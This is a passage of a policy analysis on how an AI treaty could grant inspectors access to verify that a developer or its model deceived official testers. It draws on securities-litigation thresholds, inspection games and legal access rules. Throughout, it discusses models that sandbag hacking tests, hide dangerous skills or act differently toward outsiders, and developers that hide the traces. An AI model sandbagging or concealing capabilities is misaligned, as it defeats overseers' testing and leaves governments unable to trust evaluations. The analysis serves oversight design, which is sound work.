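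| Threshold, after deceivers hide their traces | 10 | 1.6 | 0.4 | 8% |

Before deceivers adapt, the threshold prevents 84 inspections and raises the share of findings that are correct from 80% to 94%. Once they adapt, that share falls back to 80%, and inspectors catch a tenth as many deceptive models as they would without a threshold. The threshold now selects the same share of deceptive and honest models for inspection, so the treaty body would do just as well by choosing 10 of the 100 models at random.

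The effect on deterrence can be just as large. Suppose the sanction is $400 million and deception is worth $100 million to a developer, or 25% of the sanction. If an accusation is certain, the developer initially faces a 32% chance of exposure and an average penalty of $128 million, so it is better off being honest. After it learns to hide the traces, the chance falls to 8% and the average penalty to $32 million, so deception becomes profitable.

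If only 10% of deceptive models meet the threshold, P can't exceed 10%, however good the inspections are. A treaty could raise the sanction instead, but the sanction would need to exceed $1.25 billion to deter the same developer. Some developers couldn't pay that much, and the higher sanction would also fall on any honest developer that inspectors wrongly flagged.

The example also assumes that governments accuse every deceptive model (q = 1). With the threshold, and before anyone adapts, they would have to accuse more than 78% of deceptive models to deter a gain worth 25% of the sanction, compared with more than 31% without the threshold. If they accused only 5%, P would be 4% even without the threshold. The chemical convention has roughly this problem because its challenge inspections go unused.

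Hiding the traces may cost State B's developer sales. The developer could make the version on sale fail the tasks that State A's engineers watched it complete, but customers would then lose a skill they might have paid for. A developer that uses its model only internally would not have this cost.

### When the stages depend on each other

The comparison in the table assumes that inspectors would judge deceptive models equally well whether or not they meet the threshold, and likewise for non-deceptive models. This is unlikely to be true.

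A clumsy deceiver may leave evidence both outside and inside the company. Suppose inspectors would expose 95% of the 8 deceptive models that meet the threshold, but only 70% of the other 12. They would still catch 16 of the 20 if they examined every model. With the threshold, they would catch 7.6 instead of 6.4, so the threshold would reduce detection somewhat less than the table implies.

The same dependence can hurt honest developers. An odd habit that makes an honest model look suspicious to outsiders may also mislead the inspectors, as Baobab's double negatives misled both the auditors and their probes. If inspectors wrongly flagged 20% of the 8 honest models that met the threshold, they would make 1.6 false findings instead of 0.4. The threshold can't serve as a separate check on the inspectors' judgement if both are wrong for the same reason.

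People's choices also connect the stages. An accuser that expects to fall short of the threshold may not accuse anyone, so a lower s₁ can also reduce q. A long dispute about the threshold gives a developer time to destroy records, which reduces s₂. Hiding outward traces could increase s₂, because the managers who order it may leave instructions that inspectors can find.

### What Kaplow's analysis adds

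Courts, prosecutors and agencies must decide whether to end a case early or spend more on it. Kaplow (2013), in *Multistage Adjudication*, analysed how they should decide if the aim is to discourage harmful conduct without discouraging useful conduct or spending too much. He found that continuing a case helps deter harmful conduct, but adds to the expense of the proceedings and leads to what he calls chilling, people avoiding harmless activities because they fear being drawn into a case.

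The earlier example left out the cost of an inspection to the developer. Suppose it is $40 million, mostly from delays and the risk to trade secrets. Without a threshold, an honest developer facing an accusation loses that $40 million and has a 5% chance of the $400 million sanction, for an expected loss of $60 million. With the threshold, it has a 10% chance of an inspection, so its expected loss falls to $6 million. Some honest developers would release a useful model if the expected loss from an accusation were $6 million, but not if it were $60 million.

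Inspection costs also deter deception, because a deceptive developer pays them whether or not inspectors expose it. With the threshold, its expected loss is 40% of $360 million, or $144 million. After it learns to hide the traces, this falls to $36 million, well below its $100 million gain.

Kaplow calls it a "classic catch-22" when an accuser needs the defendant's records to justify seeing them. In his view, whether a case should continue when the defendant holds all the evidence depends on how common that is in cases of its kind. If most companies that commit a certain fraud leave public traces, a complaint that cites none is more likely to be mistaken, and dismissing it does little to encourage fraud. But if such traces are rare, dismissing every complaint that lacks them would remove most of the deterrence.

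For this reason, a treaty might sensibly treat the two claims against State B's developer differently. The absence of any insiders or documents is some evidence against the claim that the developer lied, but very little evidence about whether the model deceived the developer.

The right threshold also depends on what happens after access. Kaplow found that if the final decision-maker is too ready to impose liability, stricter screening earlier may be the best response. He found that a decision-maker who is too reluctant to impose it can also be a reason for stricter screening. If inspectors almost never conclude that a model deceived anyone, each inspection costs as much as before but deters very little. With s₂ at 10% instead of 80%, even inspecting all 100 models would expose only 2 of the 20 deceptive ones. Because probes have done so badly on sandbagging, this is a serious objection to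 easy access for claims about why a model failed a test.

Kaplow doubts that the standard of proof should always rise from one stage to the next, though lawyers usually assume it should. This is partly because, by a later stage, earlier spending is already lost and stopping would save less. His later paper, Kaplow (2017), *Optimal Multistage Adjudication*, concludes that the best rule for an early stage differs in kind from the best rule for assigning liability. A treaty's standard for granting access should therefore depend on how much the inspection would cost and what it is likely to reveal, and not simply be a weaker version of the standard for a finding.

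### How accusers and developers respond to each other

So far q has been a fixed number, but governments choose whether to make accusations. Mathematicians who worked on arms control in the 1960s studied similar choices as "inspection games". If every developer is honest, a government has no reason to pay for inspections, but without inspections developers have no reason to be honest. Neither situation can last, so in the simplest version of the game developers sometimes deceive and governments sometimes inspect.

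This example uses the same gain of $100 million, sanction of $400 million and 80% detection rate, and leaves out false findings and the developer's inspection costs. A developer is indifferent between honesty and deception when the chance of inspection is 100 ÷ (0.8 × 400), or about 31%. If exposing a deceptive model is worth $50 million to the government and requesting an inspection costs it $2 million, the government is indifferent between requesting one and not when 5% of developers deceive, because 0.05 × 0.8 × 50 = 2. If a request costs $8 million, that share rises to 20%.

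Doubling the sanction halves the rate of inspection but leaves the rate of deception unchanged, because governments respond to the greater deterrent by inspecting less. The rate of deception depends on the burdens an inspection places on the accuser, including political risks such as retaliation.

A threshold adds expense because a government must gather evidence before it can inspect a model. Good evidence offsets some of this expense by helping the government choose which models to inspect. But if the evidence no longer distinguishes deceptive models from honest ones, the government spends more without choosing better, and it will tolerate more deception before it acts.

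A treaty body could avoid this problem if it could commit in advance to inspecting a randomly chosen 32% of models every year, whatever it suspected. Deception would then carry an average penalty of just over $102 million, slightly more than the gain, and developers couldn't reduce that penalty by hiding outward traces. The body would have to keep paying for inspections even after years of finding nothing. Governments deciding case by case would be tempted to stop, and if they did, deception would become profitable again.

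### Why developers might publish and log less

Developers' published reports can be useful to accusers. If a report like OpenAI's on the Medicare breach could help an accuser meet an access threshold, a developer would have a reason to leave out details, delay the report or avoid searching its past runs for problems.

Companies that backdated stock options faced a similar choice. They dated executives' options to an earlier day, when the share price was lower, which made the options more valuable. Curtis, Donelson and Hopkins (2019), in *Revealing Corporate Financial Misreporting*, found that nearly nine in ten firms that appeared to have done this to a material extent never corrected their accounts. Firms that did were more likely to face securities suits and to replace their finance chief. They were also larger and already at higher risk of a suit, so the corrections may not have caused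 all the extra litigation. Still, a finance chief who looked at this record would see little reason to correct the accounts voluntarily.

Companies can also make a disclosure less useful to an accuser without hiding it. In 2005 the Supreme Court clarified that investors must show that the alleged fraud caused their losses. Bliss, Partnoy and Furchtgott (2018), in *Information bundling and securities litigation*, used that decision to study companies that announced a restatement together with other news. Restatements announced alone were 5.94 times more likely to lead to a suit. Adding more bad news made the share price fall further but still discouraged suits, because investors couldn't easily tell which news had caused the fall.

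An AI developer could do something similar by reporting an incident on the day it releases a major update. State A would then struggle to show whether the model had been hiding a skill or had just acquired it.

A threshold gives developers a reason to publish less, which reduces s₁, because access depends on outside evidence. Removing the threshold takes away that reason, but inspectors then read more developers' logs, so developers have more reason to keep fewer of them, which reduces s₂. Suppose poor logs cut s₂ from 80% to 40%. If an accusation is certain, the chance of exposure falls to 16% with the threshold and 40% without it. Deception that gains a developer 25% of the sanction would still be deterred without the threshold, but not with it.

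A treaty that relies on inspections needs rules on what developers must record and how long they must keep the records. It could also reduce the sanction for developers that report problems themselves. Barring accusers from using these reports would protect honest developers, but State A might then have to ignore the best evidence available.

### Deterring a developer and changing a model

A fine can influence the people who decide how to train a model, what to tell its testers and when to release it, but it doesn't alter the weights of an existing model. If training accidentally taught a model to fail hacking tests, the model will keep failing them until someone retrains it or takes it out of service.

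Weighing the gain from deception against the sanction therefore applies most directly to the claim that the developer lied. Managers can compare the profit from an early release with the risk that someone finds the internal test report. They can also decide what evidence outsiders will see.

Sanctions can't persuade a developer to stop deception it doesn't know about, but they could encourage it to test more thoroughly, provided that they also apply to developers that fail to look. If a treaty punished only developers that knew, a developer might avoid running the test that would reveal the deception so that it could plead ignorance.

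Detection is valuable even when it deters nobody. If inspectors find that a model is hiding a dangerous skill, its developer can withdraw or retrain it, and other governments can protect their networks. So for the claim against the model, the drop from 16 true findings to 6.4 is a loss regardless of how it affects developers' incentives.

A developer acting in good faith may also remove the outward signs of deception by accident. If it trains its model to avoid every embarrassing behaviour that customers report, it may remove the behaviour that would have alerted State A but leave the underlying tendency in place. The threshold would then become less effective.

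### Which suits the 1995 Act removed

The US Congress raised the threshold for securities fraud suits, which lets researchers compare suits before and after the change. In *The Screening Effect of the Private Securities Litigation Reform Act*, Choi, Nelson and Pritchard (2009) compared 98 fraud suits from 1991 to 1995 with 121 from 1996 to 2000. They matched each company that investors had sued with one in the same industry that had a similar one-day fall in share price but faced no suit. They used the later cases to build a statistical model of which companies investors sue under the Act, then applied it to the earlier companies to estimate how many would still have faced a suit.

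They needed a measure of merit because almost none of these cases reach trial. They counted a suit as a nuisance if a court dismissed it or the company settled for at most 0.5% of its market value. Because of the matching, about half of the companies in each group had faced a suit.

| Companies from before the Act | Number | Share that investors sued | Share the model predicts under the Act |
|---|---|---|---|
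| Nuisance suits and their matches | 80 | 50% | 41% |
| Larger settlements and their matches | 112 | 51% | 36% |
| Larger settlements: no hard evidence or unusual insider sales | 88 | 50% | 33% |
| Larger settlements: hard evidence or unusual insider sales | 24 | 54% | 49% |

The fall from 51% to 36% was statistically significant, but the fall from 50% to 41% could easily have been chance. The Act therefore seems to have discouraged some of the suits that Congress said it wanted to protect. There is no clear evidence that it discouraged nuisance suits, but the study doesn't rule that out. The estimate for nuisance suits also fell, the sample was smaller, and the study didn't test whether the two falls differed.

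The loss was concentrated among companies with no public sign of fraud before the suit, as the two-stage model would suggest. This contrast appears when public signs include unusual share sales by insiders as well as hard evidence, meaning a restatement or an SEC investigation. Hard evidence alone made little visible difference. The predicted share fell by 15 percentage points with or without it, and only eight companies had any.

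In *Do the Merits Matter Less After the Private Securities Litigation Reform Act?* (2007), Choi had already found a similar pattern among companies going public. Those cases are a less direct test because the main type of claim investors bring against such companies doesn't require proof of intent.

Pritchard, Johnson and Nelson (2007), in *Do the Merits Matter More?*, read the Act more favourably. They found that allegations of insider trading matched actual net sales by insiders after the Act but not before it, and that accounting problems became better predictors of how suits ended. They concluded that the Act had helped to discourage frivolous suits. Two of the three later pointed out, in the 2009 study with Choi, that the same pattern would appear if the Act had discouraged sound suits that lacked obvious evidence. The Act may have discouraged both kinds of suit.

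The 2009 study also suggests that a threshold works partly by discouraging accusations. The evidence that investors filed fewer suits was stronger than the evidence that the suits they filed ended differently. In the model's terms, the rule reduced q as well as s₁, because lawyers who expected to fail the threshold never made the accusation. An AI treaty body might therefore approve nearly every request for access even though its threshold prevented many true accusations, because accusers would submit only the easiest cases.

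The size of a settlement doesn't prove whether a company committed fraud. Choi and colleagues also said their results couldn't show whether the savings to companies were worth any loss of deterrence. Answering that requires looking at whether companies behaved worse when suits became harder to bring.

### Whether misreporting rose after Silicon Graphics

The Silicon Graphics ruling of July 1999 makes such a comparison possible. It required investors suing in the Ninth Circuit, which covers California and other western states, to plead facts showing "deliberate recklessness". This changed the region from one of the easiest places to bring a securities suit to the hardest. More than 85% of such suits end up in the district where the company has its headquarters, so the ruling had little effect on companies based elsewhere.

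Hopkins (2018), in *Do Securities Class Actions Deter Misreporting?*, compared the change in restatements among western companies with the change among companies elsewhere over the same period. This should remove the effect of any national trend that influenced both groups equally. Restatements rose more among the western companies, and the increase was concentrated among those most likely to face suits with merit. This suggests that the threat of such suits had been keeping their accounts more honest.

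An earlier draft, Hopkins (2012), *Private Enforcement of Securities Laws and Financial Reporting Choices*, gives more detail, though its figures may differ from those in the published article. It focused on companies with more than $100 million in assets in industries where investors often sued, such as software and electronics. For these western companies, the likelihood of a serious restatement rose by nearly 3% relative to companies elsewhere. They also began to record revenue sooner than their sales and customers' unpaid bills would normally justify. The average increase was $13.5 million a quarter, or 3.7% of revenue.

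The revenue result could have a more innocent explanation. Before the ruling, these companies had recorded revenue unusually cautiously, and afterwards they caught up with the rest of the country. But share prices also responded less to unexpectedly high revenue, which suggests that investors trusted the figures less. This weaker response generally disappeared when Hopkins looked at shorter periods around the ruling, whereas the changes in revenue and restatements did not.

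Restatements are hard to interpret because a company has to discover an error and admit it before anyone can count it. If the ruling made suits less likely, admitting an error became less risky, so restatements could have risen even if misreporting hadn't. The backdating study, which Hopkins co-wrote, warns against treating restatements as a reliable measure of misreporting. The revenue figures are useful because they don't depend on a company admitting its errors.

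The internet boom and crash could also explain the changes that Hopkins found. The study period, from mid-1997 to mid-2001, covers the peak of the boom and the crash that followed, which may have affected Silicon Valley differently from technology companies elsewhere. But most of the changes clustered around the date of the ruling, which makes this explanation less likely.

Brogaard, Le and colleagues (2020) reached the opposite conclusion about the same ruling, finding that the reduced threat of suits did not lead managers to manipulate earnings excessively and that share prices rose at companies with many institutional investors. Johnson, Nelson and Pritchard had earlier found that western companies' shares also rose after the ruling, especially at the companies most at risk of a suit. If shareholders had expected a wave of fraud, share prices should have fallen.

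These findings may be compatible. Shareholders pay for suits through the company, so most shareholders could gain from fewer suits even if a minority of companies became less honest. The published Hopkins article supports this explanation. Restatements rose mainly among affected companies whose shares had responded worst to the ruling, so investors may have had some idea of which managers needed watching.

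Managers might also have switched to methods that rarely lead to lawsuits. They can raise profits by cutting research spending or producing more than they need, without misstating anything in the accounts. According to the CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Does Litigation Encourage or Deter Real Earnings Management?*, earlier studies found that companies did more of this after a 2002 law tightened oversight of their accounts. A change of method can therefore look like better behaviour in a study that measures only accounting manipulation. AI developers could likewise respond to a narrow threshold by switching to methods it doesn't cover.

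It is also surprising that suits deter managers at all. The 2012 draft cites an estimate that executives and directors personally contribute only about 0.4% of settlements, and that companies and insurers pay nearly all the rest. Gary Winnick, who founded the telecoms company Global Crossing, paid $55 million towards a settlement, but he had earned more than $730 million from selling shares before the company collapsed. An AI treaty that fined only the developer could leave managers better off for having misled the testers.

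The Silicon Graphics ruling is also no longer the current rule. *Securities Class Actions and Conditional Conservatism* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2022) treats the Supreme Court's 2007 Tellabs decision as having effectively reversed it. Tellabs made suits easier to bring in California, although it was stricter than the test the appeals court in Chicago had used. Any increase in misreporting after 1999 is therefore evidence about the effect of an exceptionally high threshold, and the Tellabs standard might have a smaller effect.

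### How much fraud stays hidden

These studies compare thresholds, but they don't measure how often anyone catches a fraud. Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2023) estimated this in *How pervasive is corporate fraud?*, using the collapse of the audit firm Arthur Andersen in 2002. Andersen's former clients came under extra scrutiny, which made frauds already under way more likely to be discovered. Comparing these companies with others shows roughly how much fraud normally stays hidden, provided that Andersen's clients had been no more dishonest than other auditors' clients.

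Their evidence suggests that only a third of corporate frauds are detected in normal times, and that about 10% of large listed companies commit securities fraud each year. They consider their estimate of the undetected share a minimum, because even extra scrutiny misses some frauds.

The estimated one-third chance of detection and the 32% in the invented example measure different things, and their closeness is a coincidence. The estimate covers frauds exposed by any route, including journalists, employees and regulators, so it doesn't show how many of the hidden frauds an easier pleading rule would have revealed. If nobody suspects a company, q is zero, and lowering the threshold makes no difference.

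If most corporate fraud goes undetected, accusers will probably miss a great deal of AI deception too. A skill that an AI hides probably goes undetected more often than fraud does, because it leaves no cash shortfall, unless inspectors look for it without waiting for an accusation.

Which cases a threshold blocks may matter more than how many. According to *Fraud Power Laws*, the largest 20% of detected misstatements account for 92% of the total amount misstated. In securities law, a threshold that blocked many small cases but let through the largest would therefore do limited harm. Large frauds probably leave more public evidence, because they cause larger corrections and steeper falls in the share price. But an AI's hidden skill at cyberattacks could be extremely dangerous and leave no more evidence than a trivial skill, so an AI threshold might block the most serious cases.

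## Limited access before a full showing

If the same evidence threshold applies to everything the developer holds, State A needs as much evidence to see a dated test report as to see the weights. Some legal systems avoid this by requiring less evidence for narrower access, or by letting someone other than the accuser inspect the material.

### Less evidence for fewer records

Delaware, the legal home of many large American companies, gives stockholders a right to inspect a company's books and records before they sue. A stockholder who wants to investigate wrongdoing must show a "credible basis" for suspecting it, which means some evidence that it may have occurred, even if that evidence falls well short of showing that it did. In *Seinfeld v. Verizon Communications* (2006), the Delaware Supreme Court called this the "lowest possible burden of proof", because any lower standard would accept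 mere suspicion.

Frank Seinfeld couldn't meet even this test. He believed Verizon had overpaid three executives, who by his calculation received $205 million over three years. Under questioning, he admitted that he had no facts showing mismanagement and that his total might be wrong. He argued that the rule was circular, because a stockholder with evidence would sue, and one without a whistleblower or a "video cassette" could have only suspicions. The court replied that many stockholders had met the test. According to Verizon, Seinfeld's was the second request in about ten years to fail for lack of a credible basis, but that count leaves out stockholders who never asked because they expected to lose.

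The following year a Delaware judge accepted evidence that resembles State A's. A Louisiana police pension fund suspected that the mortgage lender Countrywide had manipulated the timing of its executives' stock options, but had no insider or internal document to support this. The fund's expert examined 11 grants made between 1997 and 2002. The share price had risen by an average of about 11% in the 15 trading days after each grant, more than chance would easily explain. His method couldn't show whether Countrywide had falsified the dates or granted the options just before releasing good news.

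In *Louisiana Municipal Police Employees' Retirement System v. Countrywide Financial Corporation* (2007), Countrywide's expert disputed the statistical analysis, and the Delaware Court of Chancery judge did not decide who was right. He held that a statistical pattern alone couldn't prove wrongdoing, but that this one was "just barely sufficient" to justify access to a narrow set of records. He worried that stockholders would now bring "spurious or contrived" correlations. State A could produce such a correlation by running many comparisons and reporting only the most suspicious one.

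Since March 2025, the Delaware Code has limited most stockholder inspections to formal records, such as board minutes, the materials that directors received and annual financial statements. To get other records, a stockholder usually has to show a "compelling need" and prove by clear and convincing evidence that those specific records are necessary. Holmes, Crough and colleagues (2025), in *Recent Updates on Section 220 Demands*, note that the list of formal records leaves out informal emails, which stockholders had often requested. But in an opinion from the Delaware Courts, the judge relied on the facts a stockholder had pleaded and awarded nearly all the records sought, including some that required a compelling need.

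The credible-basis test remains easy to meet. In March 2026 Delaware's highest court let Rhode Island inspect records of the media company Paramount based on newspaper reports that relied on unnamed sources. Reynolds (2026) explains in *Delaware justices divide over issue of post demand news stories* that all five judges accepted the unnamed sources but split three to two over whether Rhode Island could use articles published after it had asked for the records. The minority feared that people would demand records first and look for a reason afterwards.

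A treaty could follow Delaware in requiring only modest evidence for access to a short list of records. The list could cover the developer's results on hacking tests and everything it sent to the official testers. These records would help more to show whether the developer lied than whether the model did. However, a dishonest manager could learn from the published list what to keep out of formal records. If staff discussed the hacking results only in private messages, the listed records might show nothing. Delaware addresses this by letting a court order substitute records when a company has no minutes, so a company that writes too little down may have to hand over more.

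### A plausible claim in Europe

Under the European Union's new Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), a person suing over a defective product must present enough facts and evidence to make the claim for compensation plausible. The defendant must then disclose relevant evidence, but only what is necessary and proportionate, and the court can take measures to protect trade secrets. The directive counts software as a product. A claimant doesn't have to show what the manufacturer knew or intended, because liability depends on whether the product was as safe as people were entitled to expect.

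The directive could let someone injured by an AI product see records that an American investor in the same company couldn't get. It would do little for State A, because only individuals can claim, and only for certain kinds of harm, such as injury or damage to private property. A suspicious test result isn't enough. Nobody knows yet how strictly courts will judge plausibility, because the directive applies only to products placed on the market after 8 December 2026.

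In September 2022, the European Commission had proposed the AI Liability Directive, which was closer to what State A needs. It would have covered claims that somebody was at fault, and it combined a duty to disclose evidence with presumptions that the defendant could rebut, according to Freshfields' *Artificial Intelligence Liability Directive*. In February 2025, the Commission said it saw "no foreseeable agreement" on the proposal, according to Verfassungsblog's *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025), and it formally withdrew the text that October.

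### Explaining why an unseen record matters

Seinfeld's complaint about circularity is even stronger when the secret record is computer code, because an outsider may have no idea what is wrong with it. Dale Underdahl and Timothy Brunner, two Minnesota drivers, each failed a breath test on a machine called the Intoxilyzer 5000EN and asked for its source code, the instructions its programmers had written. Neither could identify a particular error in the code, because neither had seen it.

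In *State of Minnesota vs. Dale Lee Underdahl* (2009), the Minnesota Supreme Court refused Underdahl's request for the code and granted Brunner's. A defendant had to show that the code might relate to his guilt or innocence. In earlier cases about confidential files, the court had required "some plausible showing" that the information would be relevant and would help the defence. Underdahl's written request contained no supporting evidence. At a hearing, he argued that a jury would have to decide whether the test result was valid and that he could challenge it only by examining the method.

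Brunner filed nine exhibits. In one, a computer science professor explained how source code had helped people find defects in voting machines. Another was a report on the reliability of a different breath-test machine, prepared for defendants in New Jersey. These two exhibits showed that machines of this general kind can have faults and that experts can find them by reading the code. That gave the court a reason to think that the search might be useful, even though neither exhibit was evidence that Minnesota's machine had misread Brunner's breath.

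State A could get around the circularity by showing why the records would help to answer the question, rather than predicting what they contain. It might cite the sandbagging game, in which training on one correct solution exposed a model that prompting had missed, and ask for the same experiment on the version that failed the official test. It should also have to explain why ordinary paid access can't answer the question.

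However, the difference between the two drivers was partly just in what they had filed. A dissenting judge in the Minnesota Supreme Court's *State v. Underdahl* pointed out that Underdahl had already won the right to the same code in a civil case, where he only had to show that it was relevant. A later defendant could also copy Brunner's exhibits. If every accuser can file the same studies, this kind of showing no longer separates strong accusations from weak ones, although it still limits what an accuser can ask to see.

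Requesting the code became a standard tactic for drunk-driving defendants in Minnesota, and the state's Supreme Court eventually assigned the challenges to a single judge. The court's opinion in *In re Source Code Evidentiary Hearings in Implied Consent Matters* reports that the company the drivers had hired concluded that the machine measured alcohol correctly. But one version of the software sometimes rejected an adequate breath sample as "deficient" if the driver blew very hard. Such a driver had to provide 1.8 litres of breath instead of the usual 1.1, and the police could charge a driver with refusing the test if the machine rejected the sample.

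The judge allowed the alcohol readings as evidence but ruled that reports of a deficient sample were unreliable without other support. The drivers' main suspicion was therefore wrong, but the search exposed a fault that had put other drivers at risk. State laboratory staff and the manufacturer had been emailing each other about the handling of breath samples since 2006. Those emails might have led an investigator to the fault sooner than the code did, but Delaware's list does not include informal emails.

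### Letting a neutral party look

How much harm a false accusation does depends heavily on who sees the records. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention's rules for managed access, an inspected state can remove sensitive papers, cover equipment and turn off computers. It can restrict chemical analysis to testing for particular banned substances, so inspectors don't learn what else the plant makes. If it limits access in these ways, it must make every reasonable effort to show by other means that the hidden objects have nothing to do with the suspected breach.

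An AI developer could similarly hide its training methods while letting inspectors read dated test results. Its staff could run experiments on its own computers while inspectors watched, and release only the scores. Inspectors would need some trust in the staff, who might substitute another model or alter the test.

Secure chips could reduce the need for trust. According to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Summary* of Scher and Thiergart's work, the chips they described could also confirm that the weights being tested are the ones the developer uses in its product. If the chips were secure enough, this check would catch an attempt to submit a weaker model.

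Harack and colleagues propose a neutral data centre that both states have checked, where computers could verify facts about each side's models without revealing the underlying data. They think a system to verify that data centres follow rules could be ready within a few years if governments made a serious effort. The system would also need special verification hardware inside the developers' own data centres, which nobody could install quickly after an accusation.

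At a secure site, inspectors can confirm that they are testing the right model, but the model can still fail tests on purpose (sandbagging). Harack and colleagues list this among the open-ended challenges of model evaluation. State B would therefore have to let inspectors train the model at the site as well as question it.

A simpler arrangement is for experts whom both states trust to examine the records and answer questions agreed in advance. For State A's accusation, the questions might be:

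1. Is the version on sale the one that the official testers examined?
2. Did any internal test before that date show the model breaking into a network without expert help?
3. Did the developer send that result to the testers?
4. How much does the model's score rise after training on one correct solution, compared with similar models known to be honest?

Each yes-or-no answer reveals at most one bit. Ten answers can distinguish at most 2¹⁰, or 1,024, possibilities, far too few to reconstruct a model's weights. A single answer can still be sensitive, since confirming that a model can carry out cyberattacks might give a rival valuable information. But State B can judge that risk for each question before agreeing to it.

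Experts who answer only agreed questions will report only what somebody thought to ask about. If Minnesota's experts had answered only whether the alcohol readings were accurate, they would have said yes and might never have mentioned the deficient samples. Experts examining an AI developer's records should be able to report a serious problem outside their questions, at least to State B's regulator. They also need to search the records themselves. At OpenAI, METR's reviewers at first had to rely on the company's selection.

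### Freezing the records

A duty to preserve the relevant records could begin as soon as State A files an accusation, before it has met any threshold. State A would have to name the model, the test and the suspected deception, but it wouldn't have to show that the accusation was probably true. It wouldn't see any of the records at this stage.

Preserving model versions is cheap. A model with a trillion weights, at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes. Fifty saved versions would take up 100 terabytes, which fits on a handful of large hard drives. The developer could also give the treaty body a digital fingerprint of each file, a short code that changes if anybody alters the file. Inspectors could later use the fingerprints to check that the files were the same, without the treaty body holding the weights. A matching fingerprint wouldn't show that the developer had preserved the right version,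 so the official testers should record a fingerprint when they first examine the model.

Logs are harder to freeze because they contain other people's conversations. In May 2025 a New York court ordered OpenAI to keep chat records it would otherwise have deleted, because news organisations suing it for copyright infringement might need them. OpenAI objected that this overrode its users' decisions to delete their chats. The duty to keep saving new chats ended that September. An AI treaty could avoid much of this problem by limiting the freeze to internal tests, sessions with official testers and staff messages about them. It should also set an end date, so that State A couldn't keep a rival's records frozen indefinitely with an accusation it never pursued.

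A freeze can't recover what the developer has already deleted or never recorded, so a treaty would still need rules on routine record-keeping. But a freeze keeps a later inspection possible and puts little burden on an honest developer.

### When the developer refuses

None of this helps if State B's developer can refuse without consequences. In Minnesota, the trial judges gave the state 30 days to produce the breath-test code or lose the test results as evidence. The state argued that it couldn't comply because the manufacturer owned the code, but Minnesota's highest court upheld the findings that the state possessed or controlled the code. State B might likewise say that the records belong to a private company, so a treaty should require State B to obtain them.

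International courts can't usually compel a government to hand over evidence, but they can take account of who controls it. In October 1946 two British warships hit mines in Albanian waters in the Corfu Channel, killing more than 40 sailors. Britain couldn't prove who had laid the mines. In 1949 the International Court of Justice held that Albania's control of the area didn't by itself show that Albania knew about them. But because such control often keeps the victim from getting direct proof, the Court allowed Britain to rely more freely on circumstantial evidence, as long as the conclusion left no room for reasonable doubt.

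The Court had good evidence for finding that Albania must have known about the minelaying and had failed to warn the ships. Albania had been watching the channel closely, and naval experts appointed by the Court visited the coast and concluded that its lookouts should have seen anybody laying mines. State A could use this reasoning if the developer's staff monitored every internal hacking test and the model had repeatedly succeeded in those tests. But it would need to establish both facts. Showing that the developer controlled the computers wouldn't be enough, because even a developer that watches its model closely may not know what the model is hiding.

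Britain also refused to show the Court certain naval orders, citing secrecy, and the Court declined to draw any conclusion from the refusal. Treating the refusal as evidence against Britain, known as an adverse inference, would have been unfair if Britain was only protecting its navy's methods. Developers also have honest reasons to refuse access, since weights and training methods are valuable whether or not anyone has lied.

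Refusal is much better evidence of deception when the request is safe for an honest developer to accept. In an invented example, 20 of 100 accused developers have a deceptive model. If 90% of those 20 refuse an inspection of their weights, and 60% of the honest developers also refuse, 66 developers refuse and only 18 of them, or 27%, have a deceptive model. If a neutral expert instead asks only for dated test results, the share of honest developers that refuse might fall to 10%. If the deceptive ones refuse as often as before, only 26 developers refuse, and 18 of them, or 69%, have a deceptive model.

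The Product Liability Directive goes further than the Court did. If a defendant fails to disclose evidence that it owes, a court must presume that the product was defective, though the defendant can rebut this presumption. The court must also presume a defect if, even after disclosure, the claimant faces excessive technical difficulty in proving it and shows that it is likely. Presuming intentional deception after every refusal to disclose would be too harsh. A treaty could instead presume that the official test result is no longer reliable, which would have serious consequences for the developer without accusing anyone of lying.

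Governments could then withhold permission to sell the model, as American regulators did with Volkswagen's new diesels. State A could do this in its own market without going to an international court, and the developer would have an incentive to explain the gap. The sanction has less effect on a developer that sells little in State A or uses the model only internally. State A could also abuse the sanction to exclude a competitor, so a neutral body should confirm that State A's request was reasonable and that the developer hadn't offered another way to answer it.

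### Access that needs no accusation

An accuser doesn't need to meet a threshold if inspectors already have a right to look, as the IAEA's do. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) assessed whether 24 of the agency's tools could work for AI. For example, the agency requires itemised lists of nuclear material, and a similar body could require data centres to list their chips. Krawec gave this idea a low feasibility rating because no international body has the power to demand lists of chips. She thought voluntary reports were more realistic, but those depend on developers' willingness to publish.

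The EU has the most far-reaching law on this kind of access. Article 91 of its AI Act lets the European Commission demand documents and other information from developers of general-purpose models to check whether they comply with the Act. Under Article 92, the AI Office can evaluate a model itself if that information is insufficient or if it wants to investigate a serious risk across the EU. It can appoint independent experts and request access to the model, including its source code, without having to show that anyone lied. A developer that refuses can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

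These powers have little track record, because the Commission's authority to enforce them was due to begin only in August 2026. They also belong to the EU, so if State A isn't a member, it could send its evidence to the AI Office but couldn't demand an evaluation or see the results. To catch a sandbagging model, the Office would probably have to use its power to request deeper access.

Illinois's audit law relies on outside auditors instead of a government's own evaluators. If the auditors check only that a developer followed its published safety procedures, they could miss the deception that State A suspects and pass a company that ran every required test on a model that deliberately failed them. Their audits would be more useful for the claim against the developer if they compared its internal results with what it had told the official testers.

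In September 2026 Anthropic also committed to hosting independent evaluators inside the company, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to do the same. Evaluators who work alongside staff could learn what normal records look like and notice when something is missing, which METR's reviewers had little chance to do in six days at OpenAI. But the companies could narrow or abandon these voluntary commitments, which give other governments no right to information. Their value depends on whether the evaluators can choose what to examine, stay after finding something embarrassing and publish without the company's permission.

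Evaluators with standing access can lose their independence over time, because those who depend on a developer for their workplace, data or income may hesitate to criticise it. But standing access is the only one of these designs that could catch a model that behaves consistently towards outsiders.

### The designs applied to State A's accusation

The following sequence is illustrative and isn't taken from any existing treaty. It requires more evidence as access becomes more intrusive, and State A's own staff never handle the weights or training data.

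| Step | What State A must show | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Preservation | Which model, which test and what deception it suspects | The developer freezes the relevant records, and nobody else sees them |
| 2. Version check | A record of the break-in and a list of every test it ran | The official testers check whether the version on sale is the one they examined |
| 3. Formal records | A repeated gap on identical tasks, compared with results from honest models | A neutral inspector reads the developer's hacking-test results and what it sent the testers |
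| 4. Experiment | That the developer's explanation doesn't account for the gap | Neutral experts watch staff train the preserved version and report only the scores |
| 5. Wider search | That step 3 or 4 produced evidence against the developer or the model | Inspectors search logs, messages and activations under managed access |

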